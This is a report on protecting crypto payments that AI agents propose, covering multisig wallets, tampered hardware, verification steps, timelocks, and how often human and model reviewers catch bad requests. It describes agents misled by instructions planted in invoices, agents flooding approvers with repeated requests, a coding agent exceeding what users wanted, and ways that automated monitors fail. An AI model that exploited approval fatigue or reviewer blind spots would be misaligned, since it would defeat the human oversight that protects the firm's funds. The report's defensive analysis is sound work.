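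A larger screen doesn't help if the wallet lacks a clear-signing description and falls back on blind signing, because the owner must then rely almost entirely on her computer's screen.

Countersign avoids this by having the device sign a plain sentence. The bank can send "Pay 4,200.00 USD to account 5520 8817 3046", and the wallet signs that text as displayed. This works because the bank turns the approved sentence into a payment, and the user trusts it to do so correctly. An ordinary Ethereum account has no bank to do this conversion. The network accepts only transactions in its own format, signed with the account's own key, so the wallet still has to decode the fields.

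### Tampered Ledger devices sold by a reseller

A hardware wallet is trustworthy only if nobody has altered it before the owner starts using it. On October 9, 2026, thieves emptied accounts belonging to people who had bought Ledger wallets from CryptoBilis, an authorized reseller in Malaysia. White, in *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets*, counts more than 300 affected wallets and losses of $86 million to $93 million. Zorz (2026), in *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft*, uses the upper figure. Bitquery put the total at about $102 million from some 315 accounts, according to Zetter (2026) in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?*.

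Martin (2026) reports in *Ledger says hardware implant in cryptocurrency wallets stole recovery phrases* that Ledger published its findings on October 13. Someone had fitted the devices with hidden hardware that could read the screen. When an owner set up the wallet, the implant captured the recovery phrase and sent it out over a mobile network. Ledger had not yet confirmed the total losses.

A recovery phrase is a list of 24 words that the owner can use to recreate her keys if she loses the device. Anyone else who has the words can also recreate the keys, so the thieves could sign transfers on their own equipment, and no approval request appeared on the owner's wallet.

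The implants left the secure chip intact, and Ledger warned that tampered devices might still pass its authenticity check, which tests that chip and may miss an extra part beside it. crypto.news' *Researcher uncovers fake Ledger Nano S modified to siphon crypto assets* describes a cruder fake from earlier in the year, bought on a Chinese marketplace. It failed the check in Ledger's genuine software, which led its buyer to open it and find altered circuitry.

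Ledger had relied on such checks for years. In an interview with Krebs on Security (2018), Charles Guillemet of Ledger dismissed tamper-evident seals as easy to counterfeit. He saw no reason to stop recommending other sellers, since cryptographic checks could prove that a device was genuine. He was probably right about the seals, but the 2026 thefts show that the checks weren't enough either.

Attestation can't detect an implant of this kind either, so Countersign would presumably accept a Ledger device that contains one. The device's approval key would be safer than the owner's cryptocurrency, though, because the key never leaves the secure chip and has no recovery phrase, so an implant that only reads the screen couldn't copy it. An implant that could change the screen would threaten approvals more directly, but the published findings describe only reading.

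Zetter reports that Joe Grand, an outside hardware specialist, found implants in several Nano X wallets and notified Ledger in March 2026, before the October thefts. Those wallets came from unauthorized online sellers, but the later implants were often more sophisticated and reached buyers through authorized shops. Users and researchers have since reported implants in Flex and Stax devices.

How the altered devices got into authorized shops is still in dispute. A German buyer who calls himself Johannes said he found implants in two Nano X wallets from different stores in the MediaMarkt electronics chain. He concluded that someone had compromised Ledger's supply chain. Ledger suggested that resellers might have bought from illegitimate sources or restocked returned devices, but a MediaMarkt employee told Johannes that his devices were new and that the chain sends returns to Ledger. Two devices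 and one employee's account are not enough to establish where the tampering took place.

By November 30, Ledger had confirmed modified devices outside Southeast Asia and was investigating in Germany and the United Arab Emirates, according to EconoTimes' *Trezor Identifies Implants in Three Safe 5 Devices* (2026). Ledger had not confirmed any case involving a device from its own website. Investigators had not identified the people responsible. Trezor, a competing manufacturer, also found implants in three of its Safe 5 wallets sold by CryptoBilis, though none of their owners had reported a loss by November 12.

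Trezor says a software update can neutralize the implants it found, but the update can't protect a recovery phrase that has already leaked. Ledger told CryptoBilis customers who had set up their wallets to move their assets promptly to a new device with a new phrase. Restoring the old phrase on a new device would leave the thieves with a working copy of the keys.

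## Making several approvers count as independent checks

One stolen recovery phrase was enough to empty each of the accounts opened on the tampered Ledger devices. A multisignature wallet requires several keys, so a thief has to steal more than one. It also gives several people a chance to notice a bad payment, but how much that helps depends on how independently they check it.

### How a Safe wallet counts signatures

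Suppose the firm keeps its USDC in a Safe wallet whose three signers are the bookkeeper, her manager and an outside accountant. The wallet's contract stores the signers' addresses and a threshold of two, so any two signers can move money. To pay the supplier 25,000 USDC, someone fills in the ten fields described in Safe's *getTransactionHash*.

| Field | The supplier's payment | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
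| to | The USDC contract | The address the wallet will call |
| value | 0 | The ether to send |
| data | "transfer", the supplier's address, 25,000 USDC | The instruction |
| operation | 0 | An ordinary call (1 lets another contract's code act as the wallet) |
| safeTxGas, baseGas, gasPrice, gasToken, refundReceiver | All zero | Fee settings, including any refund to whoever submits the transaction |
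| nonce | 41 | The wallet's sequence number |

*Multisig SOP*, an operating procedure for signers, requires all five fee settings to be zero, even though they look harmless, because a refund is a payment out of the wallet.

Software combines the ten fields, the network and the wallet's address into one hash. Each signer's device signs this hash, and Safe's server collects the signatures before anything happens on the blockchain.

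Somebody then submits the fields and signatures to the contract. In version 1.5.0 of George and Meissner's *Safe*, the contract computes the hash from the fields it receives, so signatures on a different transaction don't match. It checks for two valid signatures and requires them in order of the signers' addresses, so no signer can count twice. It then increases its sequence number from 41 to 42 so that nobody can reuse the signatures. If the wallet has a guard, a separate contract that can veto transactions, the guard runs its own checks next. Finally, the wallet makes the transfer.

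A signer who submits the transaction counts as having approved it, even without a separate signature, so the last signer may give their approval by pressing "execute".

None of the ten fields is an expiry date. *Multisig SOP* warns against signing a sequence number far ahead of the current one. If the bookkeeper signs number 60 while the wallet is at 41, her approval becomes usable when the wallet reaches 60, which could be months later. The approvals stored before the Drift theft also had no expiry.

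### Agents as proposers and as signers

An agent can prepare transactions for a Safe wallet without holding any of the wallet's keys. Safe's *Proposers* describes a role that cannot sign but can suggest payments and changes to the wallet's settings, and can submit a transaction that already has enough signatures. Safe keeps the list of proposers outside the blockchain. Someone who tampered with that list could fill the queue with bad proposals, but each would still need two signatures.

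The agent can also be one of the signers. Safe's *Human approval for AI agent actions* recommends this arrangement with a threshold of 2-of-3, 3-of-5 or 5-of-7. In its example, an agent and two people share a 2-of-3 wallet. The agent signs whatever it proposes, so one person's signature is enough to release the money. Safe claims that nobody can compromise such an account by convincing the agent to execute a malicious transaction. The agent can't execute one alone, but if someone misleads it into proposing one, the transaction will go through if either person signs carelessly.

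The number of people who must approve is the threshold minus the number of agents that sign. The last column below uses an invented 20% chance that each person misses a bad transaction. It also assumes that the agents have been misled, that people's mistakes are independent, and that anyone who notices the problem stops the transaction.

| Arrangement | People who must sign | Chance that the bad transaction passes |
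|---|---|---|
| The agent only proposes, and three people share a 2-of-3 wallet | 2 | 4% |
| The agent and four people share a 3-of-5 wallet | 2 | 4% |
| The agent and two people share a 2-of-3 wallet | 1 | 20% |
| Two agents and two people share a 2-of-4 wallet | 0 | 100% |
| The agent is the only signer | 0 | 100% |

The 2-of-4 wallet comes from Safe's *Multi-Agent Setup*, where one agent is supposed to check the other. In the sample code, the second agent executes the first pending transaction without checking it, and a comment marks where a developer could add a check. Even with a check, two agents that read the same fraudulent invoice might both follow an instruction planted in it. Safe discourages making an agent the only signer, though it reports in *Basic Agent Setup* that many projects do so for simplicity.

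Making the agent a signer means that only one person has to be reachable for a payment, and the two people can still pay without the agent if it breaks down. These advantages may justify the arrangement for small sums, but the agent should only propose transactions from the firm's main reserves.

### How a shared screen changes the odds

Suppose a wallet needs three human signatures, and each signer again misses a bad transaction with probability 0.2. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008.

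But the three signers may all be reading the same website. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it shows all of them the same harmless transaction in place of the bad one, and that all three then sign. In the other 95% of cases they check independently as before. The chance that the bad transaction passes is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576

or about 0.058, seven times the earlier figure. The shared screen accounts for 87% of it.

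If *c* is the chance of the shared failure, *p* is the chance that one signer misses the problem without it, and *k* is the number of signatures required, the chance that all *k* signers miss the problem is *c* + (1 − *c*)*pᵏ*. Requiring more signatures shrinks only the second term.

| Signatures required | Independent mistakes only | With a 5% shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.088 |
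| 3 | 0.008 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.050 |

Requiring five signatures instead of three barely reduces the risk, and no number of signers can bring it below 5%. Halving the chance of a false screen would reduce the risk with three signers to about 3.3%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but the shared term is unlikely to be negligible. Safe Research's *Cosigners* (2025) observes that many users have much the same setup, with one kind of hardware wallet, a popular browser wallet and a familiar web application. An attacker who finds a way to compromise that setup can use it against all of them.

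Keys are also not independent when one person holds several of them. Oak Security's *Multisig Treasury Operations Setup Guide for Web3 Teams* warns that a 3-of-5 wallet whose five keys belong to two people is closer to 1-of-2. One of the two people will have at least three keys, enough to empty the wallet alone.

Signers can also copy one another's decisions. If the third signer approves anything that already has two signatures, the chance of a miss when no screen is false rises from 0.008 to 0.04. The Security Alliance (SEAL), which publishes security guidance for cryptocurrency organizations, has signers tell their group they have "checked, signed". This helps them coordinate, but it may also encourage the next signer to check less.

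### Checking the proposal by a second route

Security researchers recommend a procedure that gives a signer evidence from outside the wallet's website. It has four steps.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Get the payment's details from another source, such as the purchase order and the firm's saved list of suppliers | A false screen, or an account number the agent got wrong | Errors and fraud in that source |
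| Compute the hash from those details on a separate machine, with independent software | False results caused by malware on the signer's usual computer | A fault in the independent software |
| Compare the whole hash with the one on the signing device | A different transaction reaching the device | A harmful transaction that was in the details from the start |
| Confirm the purpose with the person who asked for the payment, over another channel | A payment that nobody requested | A request from someone whom a fraudster has deceived |

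Many guides name *safe-tx-hashes-util*, a program that normally asks for only the network, the wallet's address and the sequence number, and gets the other fields from Safe's server. *Safe Multisig*, a guide by Patka, Arone and colleagues published by SEAL, warns that if attackers control that server, the program may compute a matching hash for a transaction the signer never intended. The signer could still discover this by reading the decoded instruction that the program prints.

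*safe-tx-hashes-util* also has a manual mode, in which the signer types in every field. *Safe Tx Hash Verifier for Mitigating UI Spoofing Risk* describes an offline calculator, built by the cryptocurrency service Lido, that works the same way. Entering the fields by hand avoids Safe's server, but it helps most if the signer takes the details from the purchase order and supplier list. In manual mode, *safe-tx-hashes-util* doesn't decode the data, so a signer who pastes in a long string from the website gets a hash for an instruction she hasn't read.

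For the second step, Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends a separate secure workstation. SEAL's *Verifying Multisig Transactions* recommends a program on the signer's own machine over a website that does the same calculation, because an attack on the browser could alter the website's answer. Optimism's *op-txverify* (2025) can read a transaction from a QR code, so the checking machine needs no cable or wireless connection. But a web page produces the code, so the signer still has to compare the decoded payment with the original request.

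In the third step, a device that can't display the fields usually shows two hashes. The message hash covers the ten fields, and the domain hash covers the network and the wallet's address. The domain hash matters because anyone can create a Safe wallet and list other people as its signers without their consent, as Patka and colleagues point out. Attackers create such wallets with addresses that resemble the real one.

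Trail of Bits advises comparing the hashes byte by byte. Checking only the first and last few characters is as unsafe as it is with look-alike addresses. Newer devices display the transaction's fields, and Safe advises their owners to compare each one and to consult a technical person if the operation field is 1.

A matching hash shows that two sets of data are the same, but not that they are harmless. If the agent copied a stranger's address from a fraudulent invoice into the proposal, and every signer computes the hash from that proposal, all the hashes will match and the stranger will get the money. Patka and colleagues therefore tell signers to decode the instruction as well. They list warning signs such as an unexpected "approve", an unfamiliar contract, or a batch of instructions when the signer expected only one. They also warn against relying on a simulation alone.

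In the fourth step, if an agent made the proposal, the signer should ask the person who gave the agent its task, not the agent, and call the supplier if the account is new. Patka and colleagues don't accept a fellow signer's message as sufficient proof of an address or amount, which is sensible because the fellow signer may have read the same false screen. *Multisig SOP* also has signers confirm that the first signature was voluntary, since an unusual transaction may come from someone under threat.

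Signers can recreate the original problem if they all use the same program for these checks. SEAL's *SFC*, a checklist for organizations with multisignature wallets, calls for comparing hashes across at least two independent interfaces, and Patka and colleagues recommend that signers not all use the same tools.

Even one signer who checks independently makes a large difference. In the earlier example, suppose two of the three signers rely on the website and the third follows the full procedure but still misses a bad transaction 20% of the time. The false screen now gets a bad transaction approved only if the third signer also misses it, which happens with probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The total probability that all three approve a bad transaction falls from 0.058 to about 0.018. But the independent check helps only if the wallet requires that person's signature. In a 3-of-5 wallet, an attacker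 could collect three signatures from the other four signers.

### Delays and the right to cancel

After the last signature, a Safe wallet normally lets anyone execute the transaction at once. A timelock adds a waiting period, during which people can examine the transaction and stop it.

Optimism, which runs a blockchain built on Ethereum, published a timelock for Safe wallets in February 2026. Signers first collect all the signatures they need, then register the transaction on the blockchain with every field visible (Cuesta Cañada, 2026, *Timelock Guard*). The wallet's guard blocks the transaction until the waiting period ends. Cuesta Cañada thinks a timelock could probably have prevented the Bybit theft. That seems right, if someone had read the queue with software other than Safe's website.

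A single signer can cancel a payment the first time, whereas in an ordinary multisignature wallet, a signer who notices a problem can refuse to sign but can't stop the others. Suppose a bad transaction goes to all five signers of a 3-of-5 wallet, and each misses the problem with probability 0.2. If those who notice it simply don't sign, the chance that at least three miss it and the payment goes through is about 0.058. (The match with the figure for the shared screen is a coincidence.) If the first person to notice can stop the payment before it executes, the chance that it goes through is at most 0.008, and lower still if all five look at it during the delay.

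A thief with one stolen key could use this right to cancel every legitimate payment. In Optimism's design, each cancellation therefore raises the number of signatures needed for the next one, up to a cap, which is three for a 3-of-5 wallet. The number returns to one after a successful transaction, so the thief could still block every second payment until the signers removed the stolen key.

In *Evolving Bitcoin Custody*, Swambo (2022) proposes a similar arrangement for Bitcoin, in which automated servers called watchtowers can reject a withdrawal during the delay. He argues that a delay lets owners trade access for security in a way that an ordinary multisignature wallet doesn't.

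SEAL's recommended delays are long for everyday payments. Patka, Arone and colleagues' *Use Case Specific Requirements* suggests at least three days by default, and 7 to 14 days or more for replacing a contract's code. Emergency actions may skip the delay if they can only pause a service. With a three-day delay, the bookkeeper's Friday invoice needs its last signature by Tuesday.

A delay gives no protection if nobody is watching. Patka and colleagues therefore recommend automatic alerts that include the decoded instruction. They also recommend that outsiders run at least one alert channel, so that someone who has compromised the organization can't silence every alert. They consider even a one-hour delay with active monitoring much better than no delay.

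### Limits on what the wallet may do

A signer has less to notice if the wallet can't perform the most dangerous actions. The firm could install a guard that permits only USDC transfers to listed suppliers. Three deceived signers could still pay the wrong supplier, but they couldn't hand over control of the wallet.

Trail of Bits recommends disabling operation type 1, which the Bybit attackers used. Safe wallets commonly use this operation to combine several payments into a batch, so without it the firm would have to sign each payment separately or make an exception for one trusted batch contract. For large reserves, Patka and colleagues recommend that cold wallets make only basic transfers to the organization's own hot wallet, which then pays everyone else.

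Organizations can also divide powers between wallets. Safe (2026) describes a "Guardian" wallet that can pause a service's contracts but can't move funds or change code. Such a wallet can require few signatures because its signers can do little harm beyond pausing the contracts unnecessarily.

These limits work regardless of what the signers' screens show, but only on the route they cover. A Safe wallet can have modules, which are add-ons that move money by a separate route without collecting the usual signatures, and these need their own guard. Safe offers a setup that gives an agent a spending allowance. If a module provides that allowance, a guard on the main route doesn't check the agent's payments. Anyone who can change the guard can also remove the limits, so changing it deserves at least as much scrutiny as a large payment.

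### Automated co-signers

An automated co-signer is a program that examines each transaction and signs only if it passes. Blockaid's *Cosigner* says that the product inspects the raw transaction data and simulates the result, and doesn't rely on what the website displays. If so, a false display that misleads the human signers wouldn't affect it. Hypernative sells a service that, according to Safe, can approve, flag or block transactions under rules the customer writes. Both descriptions come from companies promoting the products, and neither includes a measured rate of missed attacks.

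Adding a program as a co-signer can weaken a wallet if the firm doesn't also raise the signature threshold. Suppose the program becomes the fourth signer of a 2-of-3 wallet held by three people, and the threshold stays at two. The program and one person can now make a payment that used to require two people. A threshold of three would again require at least two people, but all three could still pay without the program. Safe Research describes a stricter design, in which a guard rejects every transaction that lacks the co-signer's approval, however many people have signed.

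Gnosis' *Safe Watch Agent* advertises an agent that can sign safe transactions and block malicious ones by submitting a rejection. In a standard Safe wallet, a rejection is a competing transaction with the same sequence number, and it needs enough signatures of its own. Without a guard, the human signers could still execute the transaction the agent rejected.

A company that runs co-signers for many wallets is itself a shared point of failure. Safe Research notes that customers must trust the company to run its checks correctly, because the blockchain records only the resulting signature. The Safe Foundation is trying to reduce this dependence with Safenet, which went into production in October 2026. Several independent operators check each transaction, a second group attests to the result, and an optional guard enforces it.

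During Safenet's trial phase, the network flagged 1,398 of 492,628 transactions as unsafe, or about 0.28%. In *Safenet Beta Q2*, Ennis (2026) considers this rate low enough to suggest the checks weren't flagging transactions indiscriminately, and high enough to suggest they were finding real dangers. Confirming either point would also require knowing how many flagged transactions were harmful and how many harmful ones passed.

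Ennis also says the project stopped trying to detect "malicious" transactions because malice depends on intent, which the blockchain doesn't record. Safenet now aims to check whether a transaction sends money or control to an address outside the set the user intended. This is clearer, but the network has no history to compare with a supplier's first payment, so the bookkeeper's phone call is still necessary.

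### Waiting for signatures

Each barrier makes a legitimate payment more likely to be late. Safe estimates that collecting human approvals takes minutes or hours. SEAL's checklist allows 24 to 48 hours for routine requests and less than two hours for emergencies. If signers take the full 48 hours and a three-day timelock follows, a payment takes five days. A co-signer adds much less delay. The Safe Foundation says a Safenet check usually takes seconds to a few minutes during the trial phase, although some checks timed out and had to be resubmitted.

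A wallet that requires every signer's approval cannot send funds while any one of them is unreachable. If each signer has a 90% chance of being reachable on a given day, the chance of reaching all three signers is only 73%, but the chance of reaching at least three out of five is 99%. If one signer permanently loses a key, a 3-of-3 wallet can never send funds again. SEAL therefore advises against such wallets and recommends at least three signers with a threshold of half or more.

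A mandatory co-signer can freeze a wallet in the same way if its operator goes out of business. Safe Research's own version lets the signers remove the guard without the co-signer's consent, but only after a delay. Thieves who had tricked enough signers could also remove the guard this way, so someone has to watch for removal requests.

Few firms could run an agent's daily purchases under all these precautions. A practical alternative is to give the agent a small wallet with a spending limit and keep the reserves in a multisignature wallet, where the agent can only propose transactions. The signers then have to check occasional refills of the small wallet, and a misled agent can lose no more than that wallet holds.

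## How often reviewers catch a wrong transaction

The calculations for multisignature wallets assumed that each signer misses a bad transaction 20% of the time. In experiments with people, the miss rate has ranged from about 10% to nearly 90%, depending on what they had to notice and how the screen presented it. None of these experiments tested people approving an AI agent's payments with their own money at stake. The closest evidence comes from online banking, cryptocurrency wallets and coding assistants.

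### Altered account numbers in online banking

In the 2000s, some banks began sending customers a text message for each transfer, with the payment details and a one-time code. The customer was supposed to check the details and then copy the code into the bank's website. If malware had changed the payee's account number, the message would show the wrong number, so the method protected only customers who noticed.

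*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested this method with a simulated bank. Participants played the bank's customers, and the researchers altered some of the account numbers. The account numbers had eight digits, a fifth of the length of an Ethereum address. A university press release, *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), reports that 21% of the attacks succeeded when five or more digits were wrong, and 61% when only one was. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) attributed the misses to a basic limit on people's ability to check long strings.

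For banks, the 21% figure is probably more realistic, because an attacker would struggle to get an account number that differs from the supplier's by one digit. On Ethereum, attackers can generate addresses that match the characters people usually check, so the higher figure may be more realistic there.

*Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs* (Alhanahnah and Chadwick, 2016) reports a small replication with a similar result. Ten students entered transfers from a printed sheet and confirmed them on a simulated USB device. Seven missed a one-digit change. When the device also read the details aloud, four missed it. Everyone used the silent version first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

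The researchers then repeated the test online with paid participants, changing more digits for some of them. They discarded all but 413 of the 2,249 submissions, many because people hadn't followed the instructions. Of the remaining participants, 12% noticed the change on the silent device and 33% on the speaking one. Many had probably accepted everything unread to get paid quickly, so 12% is a poor measure of how many people can notice the change, though it may be a fair estimate for people in a hurry.

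In *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, Haupert and Gabert (2019) asked 100 online-banking customers to pay two invoices, using the confirmation method each person already used at their own bank. In the second payment, the researchers replaced the account number and displayed the false number on the bank's confirmation page. Many participants compared their device with that page instead of the invoice, so the numbers matched. A majority didn't check the payments at all. A bookkeeper could make the same mistake by comparing her phone with the agent's chat message instead of the invoice.

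People did better in a German study. *Betrugsschutz beim Online-Banking* (Rötting, Schmuntzsch and Paulisch, 2017) reports that 28% of participants used a one-time code without checking the amount or the account number. According to a TU Berlin presentation (2017), the researchers showed participants pictures of five situations, including a changed account number and a fake login page, which probably put them on their guard.

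To automate the comparison, Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang proposed having a phone photograph the computer's screen and check it against the bank's text message. The phone read the screen correctly in 49 of 60 attempts. But if the computer displayed the attacker's account number, as in Haupert and Gabert's experiment, the photograph and the message would match. To detect this, the software would have to compare the message with the account number on the invoice or in a saved list of suppliers.

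Alhanahnah and Chadwick preferred a card reader that many German banks already used. The customer types some of the payment details into the reader, which computes a code from them, and the bank rejects the transfer if its own details don't match. A typing mistake therefore stops the payment instead of sending the money to the wrong account. Typing the details takes longer than pressing "accept", and it doesn't protect customers who copy them from a falsified screen.

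### Risky and harmless wallet requests

After surveying wallet users, Qin and Duan ran an experiment in which people decided whether to sign six simulated requests. One group saw a copy of an ordinary wallet screen, and the other saw the same screen with a plain-language summary and a colored risk label.

| Request | Signed with the ordinary screen | Signed with the decoded screen |
|---|---|---|
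| Log in to a marketplace (low risk) | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible (low risk) | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an organization (medium risk) | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Exchange or move tokens (medium risk) | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Grant an unlimited allowance (high risk) | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request (high risk) | 32.7% | 17.7% |

With the ordinary screen, about a third of participants signed each dangerous request, and about 40% refused each harmless one. Their confidence was high despite these errors, averaging 4.00 on a five-point scale for the unlimited allowance and 3.88 for the login.

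The decoded screen reduced both kinds of error, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the summary from that of the risk label. Participants mentioned the label more than anything else, and one worried about relying on it: "If it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation."

Qin and Duan state that each group had 64 people, but the percentages fit groups of 52 and 51, and several statistical tests also imply 103 participants. The smaller numbers would not change the overall pattern. A more serious limitation, shared by Hossain and colleagues' test of agent approvals, is that dangerous requests were unusually common. They made up a third of the total, and participants knew they were in a study about signing.

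### What approval rates show

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, asks users to approve commands and file changes. Users accept 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026). In auto mode, a language model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic announced the feature on March 24, 2026, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

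A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most requests may be sound. If 30 of 1,000 requests are bad, a perfect approver who refuses only those 30 and a careless one who refuses 30 at random both approve 97%.

Anthropic concedes that most of the requests are probably safe but thinks the approval rate suggests that many users click without reading. It contrasts this rate with the 39% of the assistant's plans that users reject. That comparison is weak evidence, since people often reject a plan because they would prefer another approach. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful, the assistant may have improved, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

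Users' settings are better evidence that approval requests tire people. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned approvals off or told the assistant to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals off.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Researchers can measure how often people catch bad requests only if they know which requests are bad, so Anthropic planted them in a study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect.

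Of 1,053 dangerous commands, testers refused only 143, or 13.6%, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer's block rate didn't change with session length.

Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison, and the conditions were unfavorable to the testers, who had no code of their own to lose. Some may have reasoned that a destructive command could do little harm in a test environment. A bookkeeper might check an unfamiliar account number more carefully, or might find the problem harder to see than a plainly dangerous command. Even so, 1,053 is a large sample, and the result is bad enough that a company shouldn't assume, without testing, that its own staff do much better.

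### What repeated requests do

The more bad payments an agent proposes, the more likely the approver is to let at least one through. If the approver misses a bad payment with probability *p* and judges each request independently, the chance of approving at least one of *n* bad requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 20%, that chance is 49% for three requests and 99% for 20.

The formula roughly fits the flooding tests by Kodathala and colleagues. Their simulated approver always gave in when the agent could make unlimited requests, and gave in 45% to 60% of the time when ASU locked the agent out after three refusals. A person may behave differently, because a second identical request might make her suspicious, or she might accept it to make the requests stop.

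Repeated requests can also make reviewers less attentive when the agent is honest. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is consistent with this, although Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when each tester saw the dangerous command. Testers who worked through more requests may have been faster and less careful from the start.

Asking for approval less often can reduce fatigue, but it leaves more actions unchecked. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who becomes more likely to accept with each request in a session. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when every action needed approval and in 62% when none did. When the approval rules covered only payment amounts and new payees, the rate was 31%, and most of the successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of the policies changed under other assumptions about fatigue, so a real office can't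 use these figures to choose the best threshold.

### Language models as approvers

Anthropic made its automated reviewer the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, so for many users a language model now makes the first decision about whether to allow an action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

How well a model reviews transactions depends heavily on what it reads. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 models from nine companies 23 harmful requests and 11 similar harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's summary, and 98% when they saw the trusted screen, built from the proposal's own fields. The worst model improved from 13% to 90%. Removing the agent's explanation from the trusted screen made almost no difference, so these models read the fields, unlike the program that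 always accepted the agent's claims. The experiment cost $8.48, roughly a tenth of a cent per decision.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests on the trusted screen, but they cited the dummy text in the test messages in 88 of those 103 refusals. Without those 88, the refusal rate would be about 2%. The catch rate for harmful requests would still be 92% if every refusal that mentioned the dummy text counted as a miss, so the dummy text doesn't explain why the catch rate is high.

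The models did worst on harmful requests in which the agent had swapped one value for another, refusing 88% of them. Some accepted the new value because it looked plausible. A fraudulent account number usually looks plausible too, so an approver, human or model, needs the supplier's saved number to compare it with.

Anthropic tested an earlier version of its reviewer on real events. The reviewer allowed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The first stage, a fast filter, missed only 6.6% of the unwanted actions on its own but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. The second stage, which reasons about whatever the filter flags, removed most of the false alarms but also allowed some of the unwanted actions the filter had caught.

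### Whether a model reviewer fails independently

Using a different company's model doesn't make the review independent if both models rely on the same false account. In Kodathala and colleagues' test with the hidden blind copy, all 15 models approved the email based on the agent's summary and refused it when they saw the fields. A falsified website can similarly mislead every signer of a multisignature wallet.

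Anthropic shows its reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It removes the agent's own messages, in which the agent might argue for a bad action, and the content of files and web pages, which might contain planted instructions. The reviewer performed worse when the engineers left this material in. But without it, the reviewer can't tell where a value came from. If the bookkeeper told the agent to "pay the invoice", such a reviewer wouldn't see the account number or amount on the invoice, and would need both from a source the agent can't change.

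Separating the evidence doesn't prevent two models from making the same error of judgment. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized it. The agent had presumably misread the user in much the same way. This suggests that the errors overlap, but Anthropic didn't measure how much. A direct test would compare how many of an agent's real mistakes a reviewer catches when it is built on the same model as the agent and when it is built on a different one.

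Anthropic's study of testers does make it possible to estimate how far people's errors overlap with a model's. This table follows from its published counts:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the two had failed independently, about 100 commands would have gotten past both. The actual number was 110, so their failures were only slightly correlated. The testers still added little because they caught so few commands. Blocking every command that either one refused would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

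A reviewer adds more by getting information the model doesn't have. A bookkeeper who calls the supplier about a new account number can catch a wrong transaction even when no model detects a problem.

### When bad payments are rare

A reviewer with a low error rate can still be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose a model reviews 100,000 payment requests, of which 100 are harmful, and refuses 98% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. It therefore refuses 98 harmful requests and 1,998 harmless ones, so only about one refusal in 21 is correct.

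The first row of the table shows this example. The other rows apply error rates from the experiments above to the same requests. Those experiments didn't involve a firm's real payments, so the rows illustrate the arithmetic and don't predict results.

| Error rates | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example (98% caught, 2% of harmless refused) | 98 | 2 | 1,998 | 1 in 21 |
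| ASU's models, with the dummy text (98%, 16%) | 98 | 2 | 15,984 | 1 in 164 |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone (93.4%, 8.5%) | 93 | 7 | 8,492 | 1 in 92 |
| Anthropic's two stages (83%, 0.4%) | 83 | 17 | 400 | 1 in 6 |

Staff have to check about four refusals a day in the example, and if each takes ten minutes to compare with the purchase order and the supplier's records, that is about 42 minutes of work. At a 16% false refusal rate there would be 32 a day, which would take more than five hours. Reading all 200 requests would take 78 minutes at 23.4 seconds each, the time Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took with exact values on the screen. A model with too many false alarms can therefore take up more staff time than having no model.

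The person who handles the refusals will also learn that most refusals are wrong. If she starts overriding them by habit and releases half of the harmful payments, the combined catch rate drops from 98% to 49%. She should have to check something specific before releasing a payment, such as whether the account matches the supplier's saved record, because rereading the same screen gives her no new reason to disagree with the model.

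If rules send fewer routine payments to the reviewer, its refusals are more likely to be correct. If one in 100 of the remaining requests were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about one refusal in three would be correct. But the rules would then be the only check on payments that skip review.

### Testing reviewers with planted payments

If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the firm would receive about one harmful request a week. It would learn about the ones its reviewers missed only later, perhaps when a supplier complained. The firm couldn't work out what share of harmful requests its reviewers catch from its approval rate or its record of refusals. It can measure that share by planting requests it knows are wrong, as Anthropic did.

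A planted payment should look like a real request but be unable to move money. The payment system must mark it as a test, hide that mark from the reviewer, and block the payment even if the reviewer accepts it. Some planted payments should have a changed account number, others a wrong amount or an extra recipient. Planted payments should appear both early and late in a long session, since Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 requests. The firm also needs to include harmless but unusual payments, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

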